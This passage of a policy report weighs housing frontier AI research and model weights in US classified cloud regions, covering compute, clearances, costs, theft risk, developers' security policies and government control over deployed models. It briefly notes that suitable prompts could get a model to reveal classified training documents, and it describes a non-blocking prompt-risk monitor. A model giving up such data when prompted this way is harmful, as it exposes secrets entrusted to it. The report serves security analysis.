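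Experiments are one large source of demand. Before a final run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which methods work. If a team kept 50 experiments running all year on 500 accelerators each, it would occupy 25,000 accelerators. Separate experiments can run on separate clusters, so they suit scattered capacity better than a final run does. Classified regions are less suitable for experiments in other ways, because researchers change their code constantly and would need approval for the systems they use there.

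Using a finished model inside the company takes fewer accelerators than training it, at least at first. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses for it. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token would need about 10¹² operations per token, so an accelerator doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second could produce 1,000 tokens a second. Producing text is usually less efficient than training because the chip spends more time fetching weights from memory, so 100 tokens a second is a safer assumption.

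At that speed, about 280 accelerators could produce 28,000 tokens a second, roughly as much plain text as a 1-megabit link out of a weight enclave could carry. Holding the weights of a 2-terabyte model would take 15 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, plus more for the working memory the model needs as it runs. The regions' existing accelerators could plausibly support a small group of researchers using a secret model.

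Demand would rise quickly if AI agents did much of the research. If 10,000 agents each produced 50 tokens a second, they would need about 5,000 accelerators, at the same assumed speed per accelerator. A developer close to automating its research might want many more agents than that, so its most sensitive internal work could outgrow a small protected site.

No classified region could supply enough computing to serve the public, even if it could connect to the internet. CoreWeave passed 1 gigawatt of active power in the first quarter of 2026 and has contracted more than 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic is one of CoreWeave's customers and also uses other suppliers. Amazon's entire government expansion, including the unclassified part, would be only slightly larger than the capacity CoreWeave was already running.

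Developers are short of computing even with access to commercial data centres. The Times reported outages of Anthropic's chatbot and said the company had sometimes limited use at peak hours. A developer this short of computing could not move its public service into a classified region. It might also hesitate to move its research if that meant giving up commercial accelerators for fewer in the classified region.

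### Who would lose capacity

A developer that rented accelerators in a classified region today would probably be taking them from the CIA, the NSA or the armed forces. The Pentagon would have reason to object, since Stanley worried most about running out of computing power for military users.

AI developers would compete with other customers for capacity in these regions. In June, AWS opened its Secret cloud to defence contractors and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). The credits should encourage agencies to use more of that capacity.

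The 100,000 accelerators in the AWS and Nvidia plan would ease the problem but not remove it. One training run on 50,000 of them would use half the fleet for more than three weeks. Running 50 experiments and 10,000 agents continuously, as in the examples above, would use 30% of the fleet. The developer could schedule some work for quiet periods and, because training software regularly saves its progress, pause it in an emergency. Agencies would still need a firm right to take the accelerators back, and the developer would have to accept that an international crisis could delay its next model.

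A developer could avoid competing for accelerators by buying its own and paying a provider to install them, but it would still compete for accredited floor space, electricity, liquid cooling and cleared technicians. The spy agencies lacked buildings as well as chips, so installing more accelerators in an existing site could still displace government work. The developer would add to the total supply only if it also paid for a new hall or building, which would use up much of the time it had hoped to save by using an existing region.

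## Time and cost of moving a developer's work into a classified region

A developer moving into an existing classified region would wait mostly for government approvals rather than construction. The move would require six steps, and using an existing region would help mainly with the later ones.

| Step | What an existing region saves | What the developer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualify as a tenant | Nothing | Show that it must handle classified information to meet a government need |
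| 2. Find a sponsor | Little | Persuade an agency or a cleared contractor to request its clearance |
| 3. Get clearances | The provider's own staff already have theirs | Clear the company, its senior managers and its engineers |
| 4. Obtain an ATO | Evidence about buildings, hardware and approved services | Document and test its own software, accounts and settings |
| 5. Bring in weights and software | Storage, servers and established transfer procedures | Scan, carry in and install the model and everything it needs to run |
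| 6. Keep them updated | Updates to the provider's own services | Repeat the transfer for each new model, code library and fix |

### Who may rent space, and for what

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry is the best public guide to who can become a tenant, because it is the first service that lets companies run their own classified work on infrastructure AWS built for the government. Amazon offers it to cleared US defence contractors, federally funded research centres and other organizations in the National Industrial Security Program, which covers private organizations that handle classified government information. At launch, it ran only in the Secret-East region.

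Amazon expects contractors to use its classified cloud service to run AI on classified data and to train models on sensitive operational information. But the service is for classified work, and a developer's ordinary commercial research isn't classified.

The federal regulation behind the programme makes this a serious obstacle. Under *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a company can be cleared only if it needs classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. Permission to store classified material depends on the same kind of requirement. Reviewers at DCSA, the agency that clears contractors, check that a company has a genuine need to see classified information while performing a classified contract (DCSA, 2023). *Getting a Facility Clearance* (Jones),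 a guide from a jobs site for cleared workers, lists an unclear need as one of the five main reasons for rejecting a request.

Purely commercial AI work would therefore almost certainly fail the test, because it doesn't require access to government secrets. This holds even if the developer has good reason to fear foreign spies and want a safer building.

A classified contract would give the developer grounds to use the region, but only for the work the contract covers. If an intelligence agency paid for a special version of a model, the developer could build that version there, but not its next commercial model. An agency might solve this by contracting for the secure testing or protection of a frontier model. The regulation doesn't list which government requirements qualify, so officials would have some discretion to approve such a contract, but there seems to be no public example of one.

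The AI models already in classified regions were brought in as part of a cloud provider's service for government customers. This arrangement works for a finished model that agencies want to use, but it does not give the developer's researchers a place to work there.

It is also too early to say how well Secret Cloud for Industry works for its tenants. Planche (2026), in *AWS Built a Classified Cloud for Select Contractors*, points out that the only public evidence comes from one named customer, Northrop Grumman, which gave no figures for time or cost. Planche also found no published standard for keeping one contractor's secrets from a competitor on the same infrastructure. Amazon says each tenant gets a physically and logically isolated environment, but a developer would want to know exactly what "physically" means before putting its weights next to other companies' systems.

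A newer cloud for nuclear weapons data shows how far a provider can adapt its infrastructure for one tenant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, announced it with AWS in June 2026. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud with an agency-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, the category for secret information about nuclear weapons. It connects laboratories, factories and other sites for design work, simulation and data analysis, and will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme that applies AI to science.

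The nuclear cloud has a single authorization that covers several kinds of work, and a developer would want something similar because its researchers run many different experiments. But the cloud's tenant is a government agency with its own nuclear secrets, so it never had to prove a government need. A developer would probably enter such a system only as a supplier to the laboratories.

### Finding a sponsor and clearing the company

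A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, the government's finding that the company as a whole may have access to classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must request it. A cloud provider or defence software company could therefore sponsor a developer, provided it needed the developer for classified work.

An agency may also take a long time to sign the contract that creates the need for the move. Amazon reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the CIA had cut its purchasing time from 12–24 months to under six. Six months would still take up a large part of the schedule in any plan to move quickly.

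Once it has a sponsor, the company must show that it is organized and located in the United States. It needs a senior manager, a security officer and an official in charge of insider threats, all with security clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. It must also satisfy the government that foreign owners don't have too much influence. Jones notes that even a silent investor with a veto over the board can count as a key manager. A developer that has raised money from many large investors might need months just to sort out its ownership.

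DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance and says it can't provide a timeline because cases vary so much. It does set two deadlines for the applicant's paperwork, but they don't limit how long the government takes after receiving it. The company must submit its ownership documents and forms within 20 days after the government accepts the sponsorship, and its managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation within 45 days.

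Incomplete paperwork is a common cause of delay, and DCSA returns 67% of the roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages it receives each year for this reason. The government charges no fee for the clearance, so the developer's main burdens are time and the cost of lawyers and security staff. The government can grant an interim clearance while the full investigation continues, but a developer can't count on getting one.

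### Clearing the engineers

Government figures give a much better idea of how long individual clearances take. ClearanceJobs, another site for cleared workers, reports that the averages DCSA presented for contractors in 2026 were 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret one. The Top Secret average included 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the final decision.

The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees government vetting, gives lower figures of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. These figures cover government employees as well as contractors and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. A developer that needs its whole team inside the region should plan around the contractor averages and expect some people to take longer.

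Waiting times could rise or fall. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says the time for Top Secret investigations fell from 157 days to 60, again excluding the slowest tenth. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later.

For a Top Secret region, engineers may also need access to compartmented information. At a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on industrial security, an industry representative complained that contractors' problems in getting this access for their staff had gone unsolved for over a year.

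Hiring people who already have clearances is much faster. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes about two days to approve a cleared worker's move to a new organization within the Defense Department's system. A developer could build its operations team this way, but it would have more trouble finding leading AI researchers who hold clearances.

### Approving the system

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry is supposed to let a contractor set up a new classified environment in days, rather than the months it would take to buy hardware and prepare a facility. The service saves this time late in the process, after the company and its staff have their clearances.

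AWS says that the complexity of getting approval under IL6, ICD 503 and related rules often delays commercial technology by 18 to 24 months, and that specialist partners have helped AI companies cut the preparation from over a year to a few months. AWS was promoting those partners, so it had a reason to make the usual process look slow and theirs look fast. Preparation is also only the applicant's part of the work, and the official who signs the ATO may take months more.

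Azure OpenAI provides an independent check on the timeline. Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud by 7 May 2024, but agencies could not yet use it for real work. A Microsoft executive declined to say when they could because "the government has a say", according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Azure OpenAI received authorization in January 2025, about eight months later.

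Eight months is quick compared with the normal process AWS describes, and Microsoft had the advantages of already running the region, knowing the officials and bringing in a product its customers wanted. A developer's research code would be harder to approve because it changes every day. The practical solution would be to authorize the way the developer tests and signs its software, so that officials needn't review each version. AWS says its partner Second Front sells a pre-approved platform that works roughly like this and shortens the process from years to weeks. It is unknown whether officials would accept it for training a frontier model.

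### How long models take to arrive

Finished models now reach classified systems much sooner than they did in 2024. The table shows the time between a model's public release and the date a provider or laboratory announced that it was available on a classified system.

| Model | Public release | Classified system | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Azure Top Secret | May 2024, before accreditation | 14 months |
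| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Azure Top Secret | January 2025 | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | AWS Top Secret | January 2025 | 3 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Venado supercomputer | August 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | January 2026 | 5 weeks |

The 14 months between GPT-4's public release and Microsoft's announcement of the classified deployment understate how long the work took. McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* reports that Microsoft spent 18 months on the project, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, so the work must have begun before GPT-4 was public. Manson's *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024) reports that the model was running when Microsoft announced it. However, the first model authorized for agencies to use there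 was its successor, GPT-4o, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. Agencies therefore waited 22 months after GPT-4's release for a model they could use.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived faster, but AWS launched it without some of the tools that commercial customers had. A model can be available in a classified region before the software that makes it most useful is.

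OpenAI's o3 went to a government supercomputer instead of a cloud region. In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed to put OpenAI's models on Venado, which the laboratory would first move to a classified network. Seven months later, on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there. Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine.

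The weights were reportedly carried to Los Alamos by hand, which probably added very little to the delay. A drive that reads a gigabyte a second can copy a 2-terabyte model in about 33 minutes. Moving the computer to a new network, checking the software and getting permission to connect everything would take far longer. The same is likely true in a cloud region, so moving the files faster would hardly shorten the schedule.

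Once a provider has an approved service and suitable chips, the process can take five weeks, as it did for GPT-5.2, counting to the date of Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026).

That speed didn't last through 2026. By 26 June OpenAI was previewing GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and planned a broad release within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In August GPT-5.2 was still listed as the OpenAI model in Microsoft's classified clouds, according to a running log of changes to the company's government clouds. GPT-5.2 was then eight months old, so the fastest time for one model is weak evidence of how regularly others follow.

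Agencies that depend on a model are also slow to replace it. On 10 September, more than six months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in late February, the Pentagon's technology chief said about 90% of classified work had moved off the company's models, Vincent reports. The migration was rushed, and users had to adapt software they had built around those models. A developer's research tools also depend on particular models, so each replacement inside the region would require some of the same work.

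### What researchers would give up

AI researchers normally depend on the internet for their daily work. A researcher with a new idea might download a code library, look up an error message, ask an AI system for help and start an experiment, all within an hour. In an air-gapped region, the library has to pass a security check before somebody carries or transfers it in. If it depends on ten other libraries, those need checking too. The AI system can help only if a copy is running inside the region.

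No one has published a measurement of how much this would slow frontier research. One government official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a paid Claude account at home would take four hours on government systems. The official was describing an unclassified Pentagon service that couldn't run custom agents or connect to an inbox. A developer would bring better tools, so the slowdown would probably be far less than twelvefold. Still, the complaint suggests that missing software can slow users more than network restrictions do.

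Researchers would also have to work in a secure facility, because the tenant's private line into the region runs from there. The developer would need a facility near its staff, though it might be able to rent one. An AWS post mentions Westway Services Group, which offers contractors an alternative to building and running their own. Nobody could log in from home to fix a failed training run, so the developer would need cleared staff on site at all hours.

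Many of a developer's staff aren't US citizens and so normally can't get clearances. Losing them from work inside the region could be worse than the time and expense of the move. They could still contribute ideas and test code on ordinary systems outside the region, but they couldn't see results kept inside it. Research groups would be split between people with and without access, and a group's best expert on a problem might be among those without it.

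Researchers at a private SL5 site would face much of the same burden, but the developer could vet foreign employees under its own rules there. In a classified region, it would have to accept the government's rules. If AI agents take over more of the research, both kinds of site become easier to staff, because the agents can work inside without a clearance and fewer people are needed there.

### Cost per gigawatt

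The only large public figure for the cost of building this kind of capacity comes from Amazon's plan. Konkel reports that Amazon expects to spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts, which works out to up to about $38 billion per gigawatt.

Amazon's planned spending per gigawatt is lower than that of at least one commercial project. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners described Stargate, their data centre programme, as a $500 billion commitment for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. This comparison doesn't show that classified data centres are cheaper, or how much extra a secure building costs, because the two plans differ in other ways. Amazon's includes unclassified GovCloud capacity and uses some of Amazon's own chips, which may cost it less than Nvidia's. The two totals may also treat land, power supply and replacement hardware differently, and Amazon's "up to" $50 billion is a maximum.

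Amazon's ratio still helps with the scale of a smaller project. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, it comes to about $77,000 for each accelerator installed:

| Project | Power | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 accelerators, for research agents | 10 megawatts | $385 million |
| 10,000 accelerators, for slow training runs | 20 megawatts | $770 million |
| 50,000 accelerators, for a frontier training run in about three weeks | 100 megawatts | $3.8 billion |

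Most of this money would buy computing that the developer wants anyway. The cost of security is the difference between these sums and the price of the same accelerators in a commercial data centre, plus the cost of the staff and delays that come with classified work.

That difference isn't public. Amazon promises that Secret Cloud for Industry tenants will pay only for what they use, but its announcement doesn't list prices or the size of any premium over commercial rates. Amazon set aside a total of up to $20 million in credits to help eligible organizations move in. Even if one developer received all the credits, they would pay for about 260 accelerators at the ratio above.

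### Three routes compared

A developer that wants to do its own research in a protected place could rent spare capacity in an existing region, pay for a new hall in an accredited region, or build its own secure data centre. The table estimates how long each option would take if the developer decided in December 2026. The estimates assume that an agency has agreed to sponsor the developer for the first two options, and that the developer does not yet have a facility clearance.

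| Stage | Spare capacity in an existing region | New hall in an accredited region | Purpose-built secure data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the company | 6–12 months (author's estimate) | 6–12 months, during construction (author's estimate) | Not needed for private work |
| Vetting staff | 197–243 days on average (sourced, DCSA) | 197–243 days, during construction (sourced, DCSA) | 2–4 months, during construction (author's estimate) |
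| Building and fitting out | None if accelerators are free | 18–30 months (author's estimate) | 24–36 months (author's estimate) |
| Testing and approving the system | 8–24 months (sourced, Microsoft's case and AWS's figure) | 6–12 months after construction (author's estimate) | 6–12 months after construction (author's estimate) |
| Total | 14–36 months (author's estimate) | 24–42 months (author's estimate) | 30–48 months (author's estimate) |

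The total for spare capacity assumes that system approval starts once the company has its clearance, while staff vetting continues. A developer that already had a clearance and cleared engineers could cut 6 to 12 months from that total. A finished model that agencies want to use could enter a classified region through a provider's existing service within a few months, as the recent cases show.

The construction estimates are the least certain. Lehane wrote that new computing capacity takes much longer to deploy than new models, but gave no number. A shortage of electrical equipment or cleared builders could delay a new hall beyond the table's estimate, and a developer with power already available could finish sooner.

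Thiergart and colleagues' published target for a purpose-built centre is 2028 or 2029. The estimate here of 30 to 48 months is somewhat more pessimistic, giving a date between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. Work that a developer had already begun would bring the date forward. Waiting for accelerators that meet the SL5 draft could push it back.

On these numbers, using spare capacity would save roughly a year over a purpose-built centre, and adding a new hall would save about six months. The ranges overlap so much that a badly delayed move into an existing region could take longer than a well-run construction project. An ordinary region would also protect the weights less than a purpose-built centre, because it has no cap on outbound data and no weight enclave. Adding them would reduce the time saved.

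A developer can start work on its own data centre once it has the money and a site. With either of the other routes, it can prepare its ownership charts and choose a security officer in advance, but the clearance process begins only when an agency or a cleared contractor requests it.

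## Whether one protected copy helps when others stay on commercial servers

A model's weights are about as safe as their least protected copy, because a thief needs only one. If a developer keeps the same weights in a classified region and in commercial data centres, a foreign intelligence service can ignore the classified region and attack whichever site is easiest.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has a 30% chance each year of stealing a model from the developer's commercial servers and a 3% chance of stealing it from a classified region. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable ones. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.70 × 0.97, or 67.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 32.1%. The classified copy slightly raises the total risk because it gives spies one more place to try.

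| Where the weights are | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Commercial servers only | 30% |
| Commercial servers and a classified region | 32.1% |
| Both, after better security cuts the commercial risk to 20% | 22.4% |
| Classified region only | 3% |

The two risks probably aren't independent, because a state that can get into a classified region can probably get into a commercial data centre too. If that were always true, the total risk would stay at 30%. Either way, the extra copy does nothing to prevent theft. Its purpose is to let agencies use the model without putting their own secrets on the internet.

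Improving the commercial servers protects the weights much more than adding a classified copy does, as the third row shows. Anthropic is working on this. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and the company aims to complete most of a long list of improvements by July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

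### The cost of removing the commercial copies

To reduce the risk to 3%, the developer would have to remove the weights from every commercial server, including training clusters, backups and partners' clouds. It could then no longer sell the model to the public over the internet. A participant in the March forum exchange claimed that Anthropic would lose 99% of its income, but gave no source. Even a much smaller loss would leave less money for researchers and accelerators. The developer could keep selling older models, but customers might switch to a competitor's newer one.

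Removing some copies would help a little. If the 30% risk came from many similar sites with independent risks, closing half of them would lower it to about 16%. But a developer's sites probably share software, accounts and administrators, so a thief who found one weakness might be able to use it at any of them.

### What developers promise about state attackers

None of the three leading US developers seems to have promised unconditionally to stop the most capable states from stealing its weights.

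Anthropic's security promise depends on what its competitors do. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers strengthen protection once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. They should then make a strong argument that stealing their weights won't help anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at SL4. That may be too low, since RAND reserves SL5 for defending against top-priority state operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for one.

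Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, but no date for achieving SL4. It does promise to delay development if necessary in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument themselves. It would then have to match their protections.

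Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses RAND's levels as goals. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends "Security level 2+", its own addition to the scale, which covers insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google acknowledges that states might want such models, but argues that stronger security would hold back innovation too much when defenders can use AI too. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 once a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because others protect similar models to the same level.

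OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less specific about attackers. It lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logging and monitoring among its protections for unreleased weights, but its security section doesn't specify a RAND security level or the kind of attacker these measures should stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate policy, matters more for models that stay inside the company. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified those safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI was already rewriting the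 framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the rules may change.

Google and Anthropic both argue that one company's security does limited good if others don't match it. This extends the argument about the least protected copy to the whole industry. If two developers have equally capable models, each with an independent 30% risk of theft, a state has a 51% chance of getting at least one of them. If one developer moves entirely into a classified region and cuts its risk to 3%, that chance falls to 32.1%. With five such developers, the same move lowers it only from 83% to 77%. A developer acting alone therefore achieves most when few competitors have a comparable model.

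### A model used only for internal research

The SL5 draft mainly considers developers close to automating their AI research. Such a developer could use its best model only internally and keep it off commercial servers. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic thinks its systems could reach a similar point as soon as early 2027.

Such a model could in principle stay in a classified region from the first day of training. The region would need enough accelerators in one place, and the developer would need a government contract that covered the work. Everything that contains the weights would have to stay there too, including checkpoints and experimental versions.

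A developer that decided in December 2026 to use spare capacity in an existing region might be ready in early 2028 at best, a year after Anthropic's earliest date for automated research. Developers will therefore probably train the first models capable of automated research somewhere else.

Moving such a model later would protect it only from then on. If the annual risk of theft on commercial servers is 30%, three months of training there carries a risk of about 8.5%. The model would take almost three years to build up the same risk in a region with a 3% annual risk. Moving the model also wouldn't recover a copy that a spy has already stolen, and the developer may not know about the theft. The developer would also have to find and delete every old checkpoint and backup.

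Anthropic has begun testing what isolated research would be like. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a small "mock secure research environment" with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, partly to find out how much productivity researchers would lose. In May the company postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on its general security. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive.

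By October Anthropic had built prototype environments, run workloads in them and studied which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped work. It also planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little on matching physical security, which a classified region could supply most readily. Anthropic has not published how much the prototypes reduced productivity, and that figure would be strong evidence on whether researchers could work this way.

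Some of what a well-protected internal model produces has to leave the protected environment. If the model designs a better training method and the developer uses it for its next public model, the method will end up on commercial servers. Google also expects faster research to come more from several models built into a company's working systems than from any one model. A thief who took only the weights would miss part of that system, but the other parts would be exposed if the developer protected only the weights.

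### A model held back before release

A developer may finish a model months before selling access to it, because it needs time for testing or considers the model too dangerous to release. The weights could stay in a classified region during this period if the developer had trained them there.

For a model that the developer later releases, the region mainly delays the risk of theft. Over six months, that risk is about 16% on commercial servers, assuming 30% a year, and 1.5% in the classified region. After release, copies go to commercial servers and the annual risk rises to at least 30%. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix the flaws that the new model can find, or if the developer had a better model ready by the time a spy stole this one.

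Testing makes it harder to keep a model isolated. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test it, and to give outside testers recommended security controls. Government testers might already have access to a classified region, but staff at a small safety organization might not have clearances. The developer would then have to escort them in, get them cleared or do without them.

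If a developer trained a model on commercial servers and then decided it was too dangerous to release, moving it to a secure site would not remove the risk that the weights had been stolen during training. A developer that expects a dangerous model would therefore have to choose the secure site before training begins, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

### A specialised government model

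A model made for one agency is the easiest to keep entirely in a classified region, because the agency's contract provides the legal basis for using the region and all the model's users have clearances. But keeping it there from the start requires a full training run inside the region, and an agency might not want to pay for one when it could adapt an existing model.

Adapting a finished model takes much less computing than training one from scratch, and the accelerators already in the regions may be enough. The developer would bring in a copy of its commercial weights and train them further on the agency's data. The adapted version, along with any secrets it had learned from that data, could then stay in the region permanently.

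The original model would still be on commercial servers. A spy who stole it would lack the agency's additions but have most of the model's general ability. In this case, the classified region would protect the government's secrets well but would hardly protect the developer's investment.

### Training methods that staff know

Spies can also get much of a model's value without its weights. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. These insights include techniques for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more cheaply.

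Better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a rival that learned two years' worth of secret methods could match a model using about an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need.

The RAND team consulted 20 experts, who rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. Workshop participants said the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An air gap and a limit on outbound data can keep code inside a region, but researchers still know how the code works when they leave.

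A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs enough computing power, data and engineers to benefit from stolen methods. Those methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some of them more strategically valuable than any single model. A leading state is the attacker most likely to have the resources to use stolen methods.

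This weakens the case for spending heavily on weights alone, but protecting them still has value. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so the RAND team treats weight security as the foundation and adds measures to protect methods. It expects those measures to interfere more with daily work because they must cover people, conversations and documents as well as one set of files.

### Imitation from a model's outputs

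Moving the weights does nothing to stop distillation, because a rival can imitate a model using only answers available to any customer. OpenAI announced on 30 September 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much methods can achieve. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading US models on several tests, reportedly with a tenth or less of the computing and budget. The RAND team attributes this partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models. The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

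An imitator also has to pay for training and may end up with a weaker model, so distillation is less valuable to an attacker than stealing the weights. A developer can prevent most distillation by keeping a model private, since outsiders then have few answers to copy. This works whether the model is on an ordinary company server or in a classified region, though the weights would be much easier to steal from the company server.

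## What changes when a model sits inside government-accredited infrastructure

A classified region could help a developer keep foreign spies away from its weights, but it would also give the developer's own government more control over them. How much more depends on who uses the model there.

In the usual arrangement today, an agency runs a developer's model for government work. The developer supplies the weights, and other companies provide the systems around them. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks this way, through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the software platform, and AWS, which ran the cloud (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

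A developer that wanted to protect its own secrets would instead rent accredited space and do its research there. No developer is publicly known to do this, so what happened to Claude on government networks is only indirect evidence of what such a developer would face.

### Who controls what

The most detailed public account of how an agency runs a model comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic only provides the model and can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down once it is running on a Pentagon system. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

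Claude Gov, Anthropic's line for national security customers, includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

No public document describes a tenant's powers in the same detail. The right-hand column below is an inference from how the government clears companies and approves systems.

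| Power | An agency runs the model | A developer rents space for its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting people | The agency and its contractors choose among cleared people | The government grants clearances, and the developer chooses among those who have them |
| Approving changes | The agency and cloud provider test each new version | An official approves the system and the process for changing it, and the developer writes the code |
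| Seeing prompts and logs | The agency and its contractors, but not the developer | The developer, though officials may inspect security records |
| Disconnecting the model | The agency or the cloud provider | The developer, the cloud provider or the official who approved the system |
| Keeping the weights | The government side holds a copy under a contract | The developer owns them, but probably needs permission to take them out |

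A tenant would have much more control than a company that only supplies a model. The tenant's main weakness is that an official could withdraw the system's approval, which would stop the research even if nobody touched the weights.

Getting the weights out could also be difficult, especially if the model had trained on classified data. German explains that the right prompts could get a model to reveal confidential files it was trained on. Agencies can avoid this by keeping their documents in a separate library. Software finds the passages an analyst has clearance to read and passes them to the model, and many such systems erase the exchange afterwards. A tenant that kept government data out of its training in the same way would have a stronger case for taking its weights elsewhere.

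### Arguments for closer government involvement

Closer involvement with the government would let a developer benefit from its vetting and threat intelligence. An agency that relies on a model also has its own reasons to protect it. Both points apply whether the developer is a tenant or an agency runs the model.

Another argument is that agencies can use a model immediately in a crisis such as a war if it is already on a classified network, whereas even the fastest recent delivery took five weeks. A developer's secret research model could also be useful in an emergency if the government had a right to use it.

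Some people also think that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use AI. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer argues that if a supplier controls the lawful military uses of an essential system, the military can't be sure the system will be available when it needs it. This argument barely applies to a tenant, because no military operation would depend on the tenant's private research.

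### Arguments against it

When an agency runs a model, the developer can't see how people use it and may not find out that the model is making dangerous mistakes or that someone is breaking the contract. Agencies have a good reason for this secrecy, since their prompts can contain classified information. A developer that was itself the tenant would not have this problem, because it would be running the model.

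Outside researchers and foreign staff would have trouble getting access in either arrangement, so fewer people would look for flaws in the model. That could matter a great deal if it were the most capable model in existence and nobody outside the region could use it.

Critics also worry that a government could have a very powerful capability the public knows little about. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for firm limits on how democracies themselves use AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Putting the best models in classified regions would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a government kept to such limits.

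A dispute over one of OpenAI's contracts shows how little outsiders can learn. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this version was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that answer. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

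The remaining concern is that a government could use its control over the infrastructure to pressure the developer. Anthropic's serious dispute with the US government in 2026 is a good test of this, because Claude was running on classified networks at the time.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

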